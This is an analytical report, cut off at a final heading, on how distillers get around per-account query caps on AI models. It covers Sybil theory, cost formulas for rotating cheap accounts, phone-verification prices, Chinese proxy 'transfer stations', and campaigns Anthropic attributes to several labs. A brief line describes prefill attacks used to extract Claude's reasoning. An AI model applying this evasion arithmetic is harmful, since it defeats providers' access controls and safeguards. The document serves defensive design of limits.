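# Multiple accounts, resellers and researcher pooling as ways around per-identity query caps

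## What a query cap counts

A closed AI model is one whose owner keeps the trained parameters private. Outsiders send it text and get text back, either on a website or through an API, which lets one program call another. Owners commonly set a query cap, which limits how many requests each account or person can make, or how much text the model returns to them. They do this partly because computing capacity is finite, and partly to prevent anyone from collecting enough answers to train a copy of the model.

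The copying technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires the other's abilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models: collect prompts, have the stronger model (the teacher) answer them, and train the weaker one (the student) on the resulting pairs. One request together with its answer is an exchange. Exchanges in which the teacher writes out its reasoning are especially valuable, because the student also learns how to break a problem down. The technique itself is legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.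 It complains that they acquire abilities for a fraction of the development cost and that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### Why limit volume at all

A cap makes sense as a defence only if a student model learns more from more exchanges, as it often does. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) trained a very small language model that initially solved 3.5 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 exchanges, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. A different small model gained 9.8 points from 100 exchanges and no more than that from 900. Khilar explains that the second model already had the skill and needed only to learn the format of the answers. If that is right, a volume cap can slow the transfer of a skill the student lacks, but a cap that leaves customers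 able to work will not stop a student from getting better at using a skill it already has. Both models are tiny, and Khilar used ready-made answers instead of a live teacher, so the figures show little more than the general shape of the relationship.

For large commercial models, it is harder to determine how many queries are dangerous. Anthropic says in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than real distillers had collected. It also found that a distilled student model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. A cap that applied only to exchanges on sensitive subjects would therefore let most of the useful training material through.

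Volume limits are one defence among several. Providers also watermark outputs, alter them to make them less useful for training, watch for coordinated activity and enforce their terms of service. Libon and colleagues combine the measures that act on access into a single quantity, the attacker's query budget, which is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher. This budget depends on the attacker's money, the provider's quotas and monitoring, and the attacker's ability to get around them, so the provider's published cap is only one input. Libon and colleagues separate the query budget from a data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has available. A cap limits the number of calls, but the attacker still chooses how to use them. An attacker with more calls than prompts can repeat the prompts that got bad answers, and one with more prompts than calls can pick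 the most informative prompts.

### Rates and budgets

A rate limit caps use per unit of time. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists limits per minute and per day on both requests and tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A customer has to stop at whichever limit comes first. OpenAI says it sets these limits to prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to overload it. All of this concerns traffic at a given moment, and the allowance always comes back. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, it refills continuously.

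A cumulative budget caps total use and does not refill. A research project might receive 50,000 exchanges for its whole life, and once it has used them it gets no more, however slowly it used them. The budget is meant to limit what anyone can learn from the model. A rate limit does this poorly because it still allows a very large total over time. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer may draw 100,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top generally available model, which comes to 4.3 billion tokens over thirty days of continuous use.

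In practice, that customer would first reach the same tier's spending cap of $500 a month, which binds at any price above about twelve cents per million output tokens. Monthly caps like this fall between a rate and a budget, because they limit the total for a month and then reset. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* includes one in tokens for each workspace, and OpenAI has one in dollars. These caps also tend to rise as customers buy or use more. Once an organisation has bought a total of $500 of credit, OpenAI automatically raises its monthly limit to $200,000. Anthropic gives new customers low limits as a precaution against fraud, and raises them as the customers build up a history of use. This makes commercial sense, but a budget meant to limit learning would have to shrink with every purchase.

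The unit a cap counts also matters. A cap on requests treats a one-word reply and a long worked solution as equal, though only the second is much use to a student model. Input tokens are an even worse measure. Anthropic doesn't count text read from a cache toward its input limit, so a customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can in effect process ten million if 80 percent of the input comes from the cache. That may suit a provider managing load, but output tokens are the best of these units for limiting distillation because they come closest to what the student trains on.

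### From the key to the principal

A query cap counts exchanges, and the provider has to decide whose exchanges to count together. Each request arrives with an API key, a secret string that identifies an account. A person opened the account, and that person may work for an organisation. The principal is the person or organisation that ends up with the answers, regardless of whose account was used. The provider sees the key and the account directly, but has to infer the rest or take someone's word for it.

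A key, account or organisation doesn't always identify who is sending the queries. Anthropic describes an extortion group that used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks. One person can also control several accounts, or share a single account with many others. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026) reports bulk purchases of premium subscriptions for sharing across teams of developers. An organisation can also be a front. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab MiniMax ran an access service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent.

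OpenAI and Anthropic both set their limits per organisation, but an organisation in this sense is a billing unit, closer to an account than to a firm or a university. In its help pages, OpenAI warns that the limits "are not individual user allowances" and advises people who belong to several organisations to check which one a request is using, since each may have its own billing and tier. Anthropic, writing about a dating-app fraud, mentions banning a "fleet of throwaway organizations".

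A provider enforces a cap on each account, but the harm depends on how many exchanges one party collects in total. If the cap is 100 exchanges a day and one party uses 50 accounts, that party can collect 5,000 a day without any account exceeding the cap. It would have the 10,000 exchanges that gave Khilar's student its largest gain in two days, while a customer with one account would need 100.

Replacing the daily limit with a lifetime one does not solve this problem, because the principal still has considerable control over the number of accounts, *N*. If the provider caps each account at *c* exchanges a day, the principal can make *N* × *c* × *T* exchanges in *T* days. If the provider instead sets a lifetime budget of *B* exchanges per account, the total is *N* × *B*, so the principal can no longer gain by waiting but can still gain by adding accounts. With a *B* of 3,000, a principal with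 50 accounts still gets 150,000 exchanges.

### Three routes around the cap

The most direct way around a per-identity cap is to open many accounts. Security researchers call these Sybil accounts because they look independent but serve one person or organization. Each can stay within its cap and behave like an ordinary customer, so a provider that examines accounts one at a time finds nothing odd. The cap relies on the assumption that extra accounts are difficult or expensive enough to get that few people will have fifty. That assumption has failed badly on the public services. Anthropic's February disclosure attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three labs.

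Resold access breaks a different assumption, that the account holder is the user. A proxy reseller, known in China as a transfer station, forwards its customers' requests through accounts it controls. The buyer may have no account with the provider, and each account the provider sees may carry the traffic of many unrelated people. In that case a per-account cap measures how the reseller spreads its load across accounts, not how much any one buyer has received. Anthropic reports that some resellers also record their customers' exchanges and sell the transcripts to labs. A lab that buys these transcripts is still the principal, even though it sent no requests and used none of its own allowance to get them.

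The last route is pooling, in which approved researchers combine the outputs that each was separately allowed to collect. This breaks the assumption that users do not share. If twenty researchers each have permission for 10,000 exchanges, their shared folder can hold 200,000. All twenty may be real, properly vetted people using their own accounts for the approved purpose, so checking their identity documents would reveal no problem. They may also be acting in good faith, since co-authors routinely share data and a group may assemble a training set before anyone thinks of it as one. The campaigns that Anthropic and the three agencies describe relied on fraudulent, bulk-bought or resold access, so the concern about pooling is based more on this arithmetic than on known incidents.

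### Two settings

How much these routes matter depends on who can get access. One setting is the public paid API, which has millions of customers. Almost anyone in a permitted country can join, and at OpenAI five dollars of credit is enough to reach the first paid tier. The provider knows little about most of these people and cannot read a research plan from each. Honest use ranges from a few questions a week to automated systems that run all day, so heavy use alone is weak evidence of misuse. There is no inherent limit on how many accounts one principal might hold, and those accounts are hard to find, since fifty among 100,000 are only 0.05 percent of the total.

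The other setting is a vetted research programme, with dozens or hundreds of participants whom the provider has approved by name. Here, per-person caps also limit the total. If 200 researchers may each make 100 exchanges a day, the whole programme can extract at most 20,000 a day, regardless of who shares with whom, as long as all 200 are genuine. The provider can also start with an acceptable total and divide it among the participants. But people have a reason to fake membership when it brings wider access. Anthropic named security research programmes, along with educational accounts and start-up organisations, among the pathways "most commonly exploited" for setting up fraudulent accounts.

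Some programmes might go further and use an enclave, a controlled computing environment where outsiders study a model and outputs leave only after review. The provider can then count what leaves the enclave as well as the queries made inside it. A researcher could run 10,000 exchanges inside and take out one table of scores, which would be nearly useless for training a student model. The provider can therefore limit what leaves much more tightly than what researchers may look at, as long as nobody can train a student model inside.

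In both settings, the task is to enforce a limit on total extraction without overburdening honest users. Total extraction is the amount that reaches the principal. To know whether its limit works, a provider must estimate that amount, which it cannot do by counting banned accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses this measure, reporting early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

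The condition about honest users makes the task difficult. A provider that feared parties with 50 accounts could restore its intended limit of 100 exchanges a day per party by lowering the cap to two per account. The distiller could respond by opening more accounts. Every honest customer who had been using the full allowance would lose 98 percent of it and could not do the same without breaking the rules.

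## Working out how many accounts defeat a cap, and at what price

A distiller with 50 accounts, each capped at 100 exchanges a day, can collect 5,000 exchanges a day. If the provider cut the cap to two, the distiller would need 2,500 accounts to collect as many. Whether that would stop anyone depends on the price of an account and on whether the provider can tell that the accounts belong together. Computer scientists were working on how to detect linked accounts about twenty years before anyone worried about capping queries to a language model.

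### Telling identities apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur analyses how one participant can pose as several in peer-to-peer systems, where many computers share work or storage with nobody in charge. These systems often give the same job to several machines to limit the damage one hostile machine can do. This fails if the several machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur distinguishes the entity, the actual participant, from the identities it presents to others. He asks whether a participant that knows nothing about the others can ensure that each identity it accepts belongs to a different entity.

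His model gives the defender several advantages. Every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can block the network, and cryptography prevents anyone from forging another participant's identity. But there is no trusted authority to verify identities, so a participant can check a newcomer only by testing it directly or by taking the word of identities it has already accepted.

A direct test sets a task that one entity could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large amount of random data. Douceur proves that an entity with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass. He also proves that if the tests happen at different times, an entity can pass as any number of participants, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.

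Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a participant accepts any newcomer that ten accepted identities vouch for. A group that controls ten accepted identities can then vouch for as many false ones as it likes. Even an entity with minimal resources can get several identities accepted if the honest participants test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest participants, it can show a different identity to each group of ten and get ten identities accepted.

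To rule all this out, the participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity simultaneously. They would also have to require more vouching identities than there are faulty entities in the whole system. Douceur thinks no large system can meet these conditions and concludes that such a system needs an authority to certify identities. Later researchers found few ways around this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the subject and found that about half either proposed certification or described the problem without solving it.

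An AI company relies on phone carriers, card issuers and governments to find out who is behind an account, so running its own service doesn't by itself give it the authority that Douceur's participants lack. Douceur calls this kind of reliance implicit certification and warns that an unrelated change elsewhere can break it. His example is a storage system that told machines apart by their internet addresses, a method that a proposed privacy feature for the next generation of addresses would have undermined. Similarly, a phone carrier issues numbers to sell phone service, and may be willing to sell one customer a thousand of them.

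Douceur's first result applies directly if the resource is money. If the poorest honest customer can pass a check by spending a dollar, a party with $10,000 can pass it 10,000 times. But his proofs cover only resource tests and vouching. They leave open whether a provider could later tell from the accounts' behavior that they serve one principal.

### The cost of free names

A provider gains little by catching a distiller's account if the distiller can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), looking at auction sites and online support groups where people could shed a bad reputation by registering again.

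In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the past behaviour attached to each name. Newcomers replace a fixed share of the players each round. When players cannot change names, they can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, drop the name and return looking like a newcomer.

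The remedy is to let veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. Veterans then have a reason to keep their old names, since anyone who takes a new one is treated as a newcomer again. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average gain per player falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when one player in ten leaves. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does appreciably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If everybody instead stopped cooperating after any offence, newcomers would not have to be singled out, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

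Free names therefore put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. The provider can shift that burden, for instance by charging an entry fee, but Friedman and Resnick point out that people value money differently. A fee high enough to deter the rich shuts out the poor, and even the best compromise may exclude some honest people while failing to deter the wealthiest cheats. This is a serious problem for an AI company, because its honest customers include students and its distillers include large corporations. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once, which an intermediary could issue without learning which name belongs to whom. That would work, but the intermediary must first know that each applicant is a different person, so it has to be the kind of authority that Douceur said was necessary.

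### The price of an exchange

Suppose a party wants *Q* exchanges from a provider that caps each account at *q* exchanges a day. Let *L* be the account lifetime, the number of days between an account's first use and its ban or abandonment. An account used to the full yields *qL* exchanges, so the party uses up

*N* = *Q* / (*qL*)

accounts. If each account costs *c* dollars, identities add *c*/(*qL*) dollars to the price of each exchange.

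With *c* = $1, *q* = 100 and *L* = 5, an account yields 500 exchanges at an added cost of $0.002 each. A million exchanges would take 2,000 accounts and cost $2,000. The party could finish in 50 days by running 200 accounts at a time and replacing them every five days, or in ten days by running 1,000 at a time and replacing them once. The total cost is the same, though the provider may notice 1,000 accounts more easily than 200.

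The party must also pay for its use of the model. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent, and the identities add a fifth to the cost of use. Anthropic says some of the distillers' suppliers pay with stolen cards. For a party that does this, the accounts may be the main expense.

Halving either *q* to 50 or *L* to two and a half days doubles the distiller's added cost to $0.004. The lower cap restricts every honest customer who was using more than 50 exchanges a day, whereas faster bans affect honest customers only when the provider bans them by mistake. Doubling *c* would also double the distiller's added cost, and honest customers pay *c* only once, when they sign up. So a provider should generally shorten the lifetime of bad accounts before it tightens the cap, if it can do so without many false bans.

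The formula treats *q* and *L* as independent, but they probably aren't. An account that runs at its limit every day looks more suspicious than one that sends a few requests, so a distiller might stay below the cap to keep accounts for longer. If halving daily use more than doubles an account's lifetime, each exchange becomes cheaper, and the cap may have no effect on the distiller.

### Allowances that grow with account age

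Banning an account early helps only if it has exchanges left to use. Suppose a provider allows 3,000 exchanges a month with no daily limit. A distiller can use all 3,000 on the first day, at $0.0003 each for a one-dollar account, and a ban on the second day is then no more effective than one on the thirtieth. A limit of 100 a day allows the same monthly total, but a ban after five days would hold the account to 500.

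The provider can also set a lower cap for new accounts. Suppose an account gets 10 exchanges on its first day, 20 on its second and so on, up to 100 a day from the tenth day onward. The table shows how many exchanges an account yields under each rule before the provider bans it, and the price per exchange if the account costs a dollar.

| Allowance | Banned after 1 day | Banned after 5 days | Banned after 10 days |
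|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 a month, usable at once | 3,000 ($0.0003) | 3,000 ($0.0003) | 3,000 ($0.0003) |
| 100 a day from the start | 100 ($0.01) | 500 ($0.002) | 1,000 ($0.001) |
| Rising by 10 a day to 100 | 10 ($0.10) | 150 ($0.0067) | 550 ($0.0018) |

Faster bans also raise the distiller's cost more under the rising allowance. Cutting an account's lifetime from ten days to five doubles the cost under a flat daily cap but multiplies it by 3.7 under the rising one, because the lost days are those with the largest allowances. An honest customer who stays for a year loses 450 of 36,500 exchanges to the rising allowance, or about 1.2 percent.

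This is a form of dues. Friedman and Resnick note that slow starts are less efficient than fees, because nobody gains what the newcomer loses. Among honest customers, it falls hardest on companies that launch a product and need heavy use from the first week. A provider could make exceptions for customers it has checked by hand, or it could take a deposit. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits that a player forfeits for bad behaviour, but they caution that somebody must have the authority to judge the behaviour. An AI company already makes such judgments when it bans people. A $50 deposit would raise *c* by $50 for a distiller who loses it and cost an honest customer only the temporary use of the money, but a deposit paid with a stolen card would deter nobody.

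If the allowance depends only on the registration date, a distiller can also open accounts weeks ahead and leave them idle until they qualify for the full amount. The provider should therefore count days of ordinary paid use, which cost the distiller money and give the provider activity to examine. Anthropic and OpenAI already raise limits as customers build up use or spending, as described above. Since Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also prevented new API accounts from altering the instructions or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, a technique attackers often use to make Claude reveal that reasoning.

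### What an account costs

Most large online services make new users enter a code from a text message, assuming that phone numbers are scarce. Vendors get around this by running thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks this trade. According to its *Methodology*, COTSI collects prices and stock levels from several large vendors for each combination of country and platform, and gives more weight to offers with more stock. It covers more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI, and puts the typical price of one verification at around 50 cents.

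Prices vary widely by country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports averages for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. A provider that accepts numbers from anywhere gets little benefit from Japan's rules, because a distiller can buy the cheapest number on offer. Excluding the cheap countries is hardly practical, because they include the United States and Britain.

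Prices are low partly because a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling its use on popular platforms, and sell its use on the others for whatever they can get. Each platform may limit a number to one account, but the platforms do not check numbers together, much like Douceur's participants who test identities at different times.

List prices somewhat understate the real cost. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If the buyer also pays for failures, each successful verification at a list price of 26 cents costs $1.24 at the lower rate and 29 cents at the higher. The researchers attribute much of the gap to virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block, while a physical SIM from an ordinary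 carrier is hard to tell from a real customer's. Heavy demand may also raise prices. In the month before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp.

Governments can affect the supply, but so far the vendors have adapted. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, the vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025. Those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

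The phone number is only part of *c*. A paid account also needs an email address, a means of payment and an internet connection that does not reveal its owner. Anthropic says that one pool of accounts used by Alibaba relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that pass traffic through home connections. A dollar is a convenient round figure for the total, and the results scale with it. Stronger identity checks work by raising *c*. At 26 cents each, identities would add $0.0005 to each exchange in the example above, and at $4.93 they would add about a cent, doubling the assumed price of use.

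### When an account is worth more than it costs

Providers sometimes give new customers free credit. If the credit is worth *s* dollars, the net price of an account is *c* − *s*, which can be negative. Suppose an account costs $1 and comes with $5 of credit, enough for 500 exchanges at a cent each. A distiller who uses up the credit and moves on to a new account pays $0.002 per exchange, a fifth of what an honest customer pays. The distiller would want many accounts even without a cap.

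The security company Trend Micro saw groups open accounts in bulk to quickly turn other businesses' sign-up and in-game bonuses into money. It advised companies to add checks beyond text-message codes before running such offers. Discounts also help to explain Anthropic's finding that distillers' suppliers favour educational accounts and start-up organisations. A student or start-up discount may require a university email address or company papers, which makes the account more expensive to fake, but the discount can be worth far more than the added expense. If a start-up programme offered $1,000 of credit, a check that cost $50 to defeat would still leave $950 of profit. The provider could release such credit in instalments as the customer uses the service, which would limit what an account can take before a ban.

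### What the reported campaigns did

Anthropic has published enough figures to estimate how heavily distillers used their accounts. It produced the counts and attributions itself, largely from request metadata and network addresses that outsiders cannot inspect, and it competes with the companies it names.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that it had also not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by press time. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry rejected similar allegations by US agencies in September as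 groundless. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral and common practice that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

The last column of the table divides each campaign's exchanges by its accounts and days, as if every account had worked throughout.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
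|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not published | unknown; about 670 per account in total |
| Alibaba, as counted in June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | about 26 |
| Alibaba, peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | no total published | 92 days | unknown |
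| Zhipu | 770,609 to over 3 million | 273 | 10 days | about 280 to 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

The campaigns in the February total differed greatly in size. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which Anthropic took as a sign that DeepSeek was spreading the load to send more queries and avoid detection. Under the example cap of 100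 a day, with five-day account lifetimes, DeepSeek would have needed only 300 accounts, costing $300, for its 150,000 exchanges.

Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, used two main pools of accounts to collect Claude's written-out reasoning for training Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At a dollar per account, replacing the first pool would cost about $5,000.

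The June figure for Alibaba comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on June 10, which Reuters saw and AsiaOne reported. The figure covers April 22 to June 5, while the September total covers May to July. The periods overlap by 36 days, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5. That is about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered but still below the reported peak. The June count may instead have been incomplete, with Anthropic tracing more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

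The account figures are harder to match because Anthropic doesn't give the size of the second pool. But the almost 25,000 accounts are a total for 45 days, and the 3,500 are those active at the peak. If about 3,500 accounts were active at any one time, each of the 25,000 would have been used for a little over six days on average. Each would then have made about 180 exchanges a day during that time, seven times the figure in the table. The other averages may be too low for the same reason, especially Zhipu's, because it rotated through its 273 accounts.

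Zhipu's range has a different cause. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the system Zhipu used to clean up captured reasoning. It attributed over three million to Zhipu in the same ten days, but did not make clear whether all of them went through the 273 accounts. Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations and coding sessions through Claude and saved the results as training data, with far fewer exchanges per account.

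A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have forced Alibaba to run about 30,000 accounts at its peak, more than eight times as many as it did. Zhipu would have needed between 770 and 3,000 accounts working every day. Judging by its average, Xiaomi would not have needed any more accounts, and even a cap of ten would have raised the number it needed only from 1,500 to 2,000. The cap would have had to fall below six to affect Moonshot's relay, and a single session with a coding agent can involve more requests than that. For the February campaigns, the effect of a daily cap depends on how long the accounts lasted. An account that made 670 exchanges averaged 134 a day if it lasted five days, but only 22 if it lasted a month. A lifetime limit of 500 exchanges per account would have reduced the average account's total in either case.

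Limits designed to manage traffic would have done little to restrict these accounts. If the answers Alibaba received averaged 1,000 tokens, each account received about 860,000 tokens a day at the peak. The lowest tier's limit for Claude Fable 5.2 would allow that many in under nine minutes. At a cent per exchange, an account would take 58 days to spend $500, that tier's monthly maximum.

Even a cap that did limit use would have been cheap for a company of Alibaba's size to get around. If each account allowed 100 exchanges a day, lasted five days and cost one dollar, 151 million exchanges would take 302,000 accounts and $302,000. Under the allowance that rises by ten a day, the same total would take about a million accounts, or five million if the provider also banned each account after two days. The distiller might have trouble finding five million accounts, although the University of Cambridge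 found that vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and Britain.

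## Accounting for access resold through proxy services

A distiller can buy access from a proxy reseller instead of running its own accounts. The reseller opens the accounts, replaces any that the provider bans and bills customers for what they use. In the example above, an exchange cost 1.2 cents, made up of 1 cent at the official price and 0.2 cents for identities. A reseller charging a tenth of the official price would sell the same exchange for 0.1 cents. At those prices, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would cost $1.8 million through the buyer's own accounts and $151,000 through a reseller.

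### What the provider can see

The customer sends each request to the reseller's server, using a key the reseller issued. The server picks an account from a pool, forwards the request under that account and returns the answer. The provider charges the pooled account and sees the internet address of the reseller's server or of another proxy in front of it. The reseller does not pass on the customer's name, address or payment details.

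Every prompt and answer crosses the reseller's server, so the reseller can keep a full copy. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* lists this as a drawback for buyers because the reseller might leak or sell the text. The provider has the text too, but it cannot readily tell which of an account's requests came from the same person, whereas the reseller can because it has to bill people. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region...*, reports that the latest version of the software most of these servers run includes user management and billing for each user. So resellers often already track each customer's usage, which a provider would need to know to apply a cap to each customer.

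Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a different kind of middleman, one that accepts cryptocurrency without checking identity and then funds a genuine provider account on the customer's behalf. If that account serves one customer, a cap counts its requests correctly. But payments can be traced only to the middleman, and a banned customer can cheaply return through another account.

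Legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter also stand between customer and provider, offering many companies' models through one connection. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, says these firms charge standard rates under enterprise agreements, whereas transfer stations exist to evade the provider's restrictions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, distinguish the two by what outsiders can check. A legitimate channel publishes the route requests take, names its company, serves only authorised regions and issues corporate invoices. The other kind, which they call a shadow API, sells access on its own credentials, does not document its route and typically takes payment into an individual's account.

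| | Direct customer | Authorised aggregator | Proxy reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account charged | The customer's | The aggregator's or the customer's | One from a changing pool |
| Address the provider sees | The customer's | The aggregator's | The reseller's, or another proxy's |
| Who can count each customer's use | The provider | The aggregator | The reseller |
| Whether the provider can demand records | Yes | Yes, if the contract allows it | No |

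An authorised aggregator can hide its customers as thoroughly as a transfer station can. NSA, CISA and FBI list aggregators and cloud platforms among the routes that Chinese labs have used, and note that some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. With an aggregator, however, the provider at least knows whom to ask about those customers.

The unauthorised trade is large. Markovic reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 forwarding servers in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 hosting networks, none of which held more than about 11 percent of them. One business may run many servers, so the server count is not a count of resellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing,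 six of the roughly 30 tenants there sold access to Claude.

### How resellers can charge a tenth of the price

Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which almost nobody runs every stage. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk. Other businesses supply phone numbers for verification or payment cards that work abroad. Some suppliers hire real people to pass identity checks. The reseller assembles these inputs, runs the server and replaces accounts as they fail. Its customers include developers, students, companies, and smaller resellers that buy access wholesale and sell it on.

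Markovic's report supports the idea that the trade is specialised. Of the main forwarding software's 26 commercial sponsors, 15 sell access to models, seven sell connections through home internet lines and two sell accounts. This limits the effect of a ban, because the suppliers and customers remain after the provider closes one reseller's accounts. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

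According to Qian, customers usually pay one yuan, or about 14 cents at seven yuan to the dollar, for use that Anthropic would price at a dollar. She also reports prices of 10 percent of the official rate and occasionally 5 percent. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found still larger discounts, with medians of 94 to 98 percent at the ten cheapest of the 49 resellers he tracked. One package offered $3,333 of Claude use for 425 yuan, or less than two cents on the dollar.

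These prices do not hold everywhere. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues recorded the prices of eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at three services. Twenty of the 24 prices were between about 57 and 109 percent of the official rate, and three were at least five times the official rate. The deepest discounts may be specific to Claude, which is not officially sold in China and has a flat-rate subscription that several people can share.

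Chinese developers call the way resellers profit at such prices "one fish, three meals". The first meal is a markup on access that the reseller got cheaply. Qian's examples are free credit for new accounts, other people's unused allowances, educational and corporate discounts, and Anthropic's $200 monthly Max plan, which resellers split among several users. Resellers can also use accounts opened with stolen cards, which cost them almost nothing.

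The free credit alone could nearly explain resale at a tenth of the official price. A new account comes with $5 of credit, and the typical phone verification costs 50 cents, so a dollar of credit costs the reseller ten cents plus whatever it pays for email addresses and connections. To break even at two cents on the dollar, it would have to get the whole account for ten cents. A shared subscription would have to supply $2,000 of use a month to support a price of a tenth, and $10,000 to support two cents on the dollar. The lowest prices therefore suggest stolen payment details or some other source of income. An operator called Mo Li makes a similar point in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. In his experience, anyone whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is basically relying on illicit supply.

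A per-identity cap can limit resale somewhat. At a cent per exchange, a $200 plan capped at 100 exchanges a day would provide only $30 of use a month, so nobody could profit by dividing it up, but honest customers would not want to buy it either. A provider could instead set the cap just above what one hard-working person uses, which would leave less for resellers to divide.

A second way resellers profit is by cheating the customer, either by answering with a cheaper model than the one advertised or by inflating the token count. Some of the extra tokens are a side effect of evasion. When a reseller switches accounts often, it loses the provider's discount for recently processed text, and the customer pays full price to send the same text again.

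The third source of profit for proxy services is the logs of their customers' exchanges with the model. Logs from coding work can contain long chains of reasoning, real engineering decisions and answers that a person has checked, all of which would help to train a student model. Several Chinese developers have said that proxy services sell access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian's evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

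| Part of the trade | Qian's support for it |
|---|---|
| Open sale of cheap access | Public listings, including rankings by price and availability |
| Separate suppliers of accounts, numbers and payment | Her own description, drawing partly on informal conversations and desk research |
| Use of stolen cards | She says it happens but calls its share difficult to verify |
| Substitution of cheaper models | Customers' complaints and the audit by Zhang and colleagues |
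| Systematic sale of logs | Statements by developers; she calls it "unverified" |

Later in the same article, Qian writes that the data "demonstrably" reaches other markets, which overstates her evidence. She cites public datasets of Claude's reasoning whose origin is unclear. These show that someone collected Claude's answers, but not that a reseller sold them. Better evidence has appeared since. China's Ministry of State Security warned in June that some transfer stations secretly keep users' data and sell it to model developers for training, according to 中国新闻周刊. Anthropic made a similar claim in September, and the ministry had no obvious reason to help an American company make its case. Neither said how much data resellers sell.

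### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

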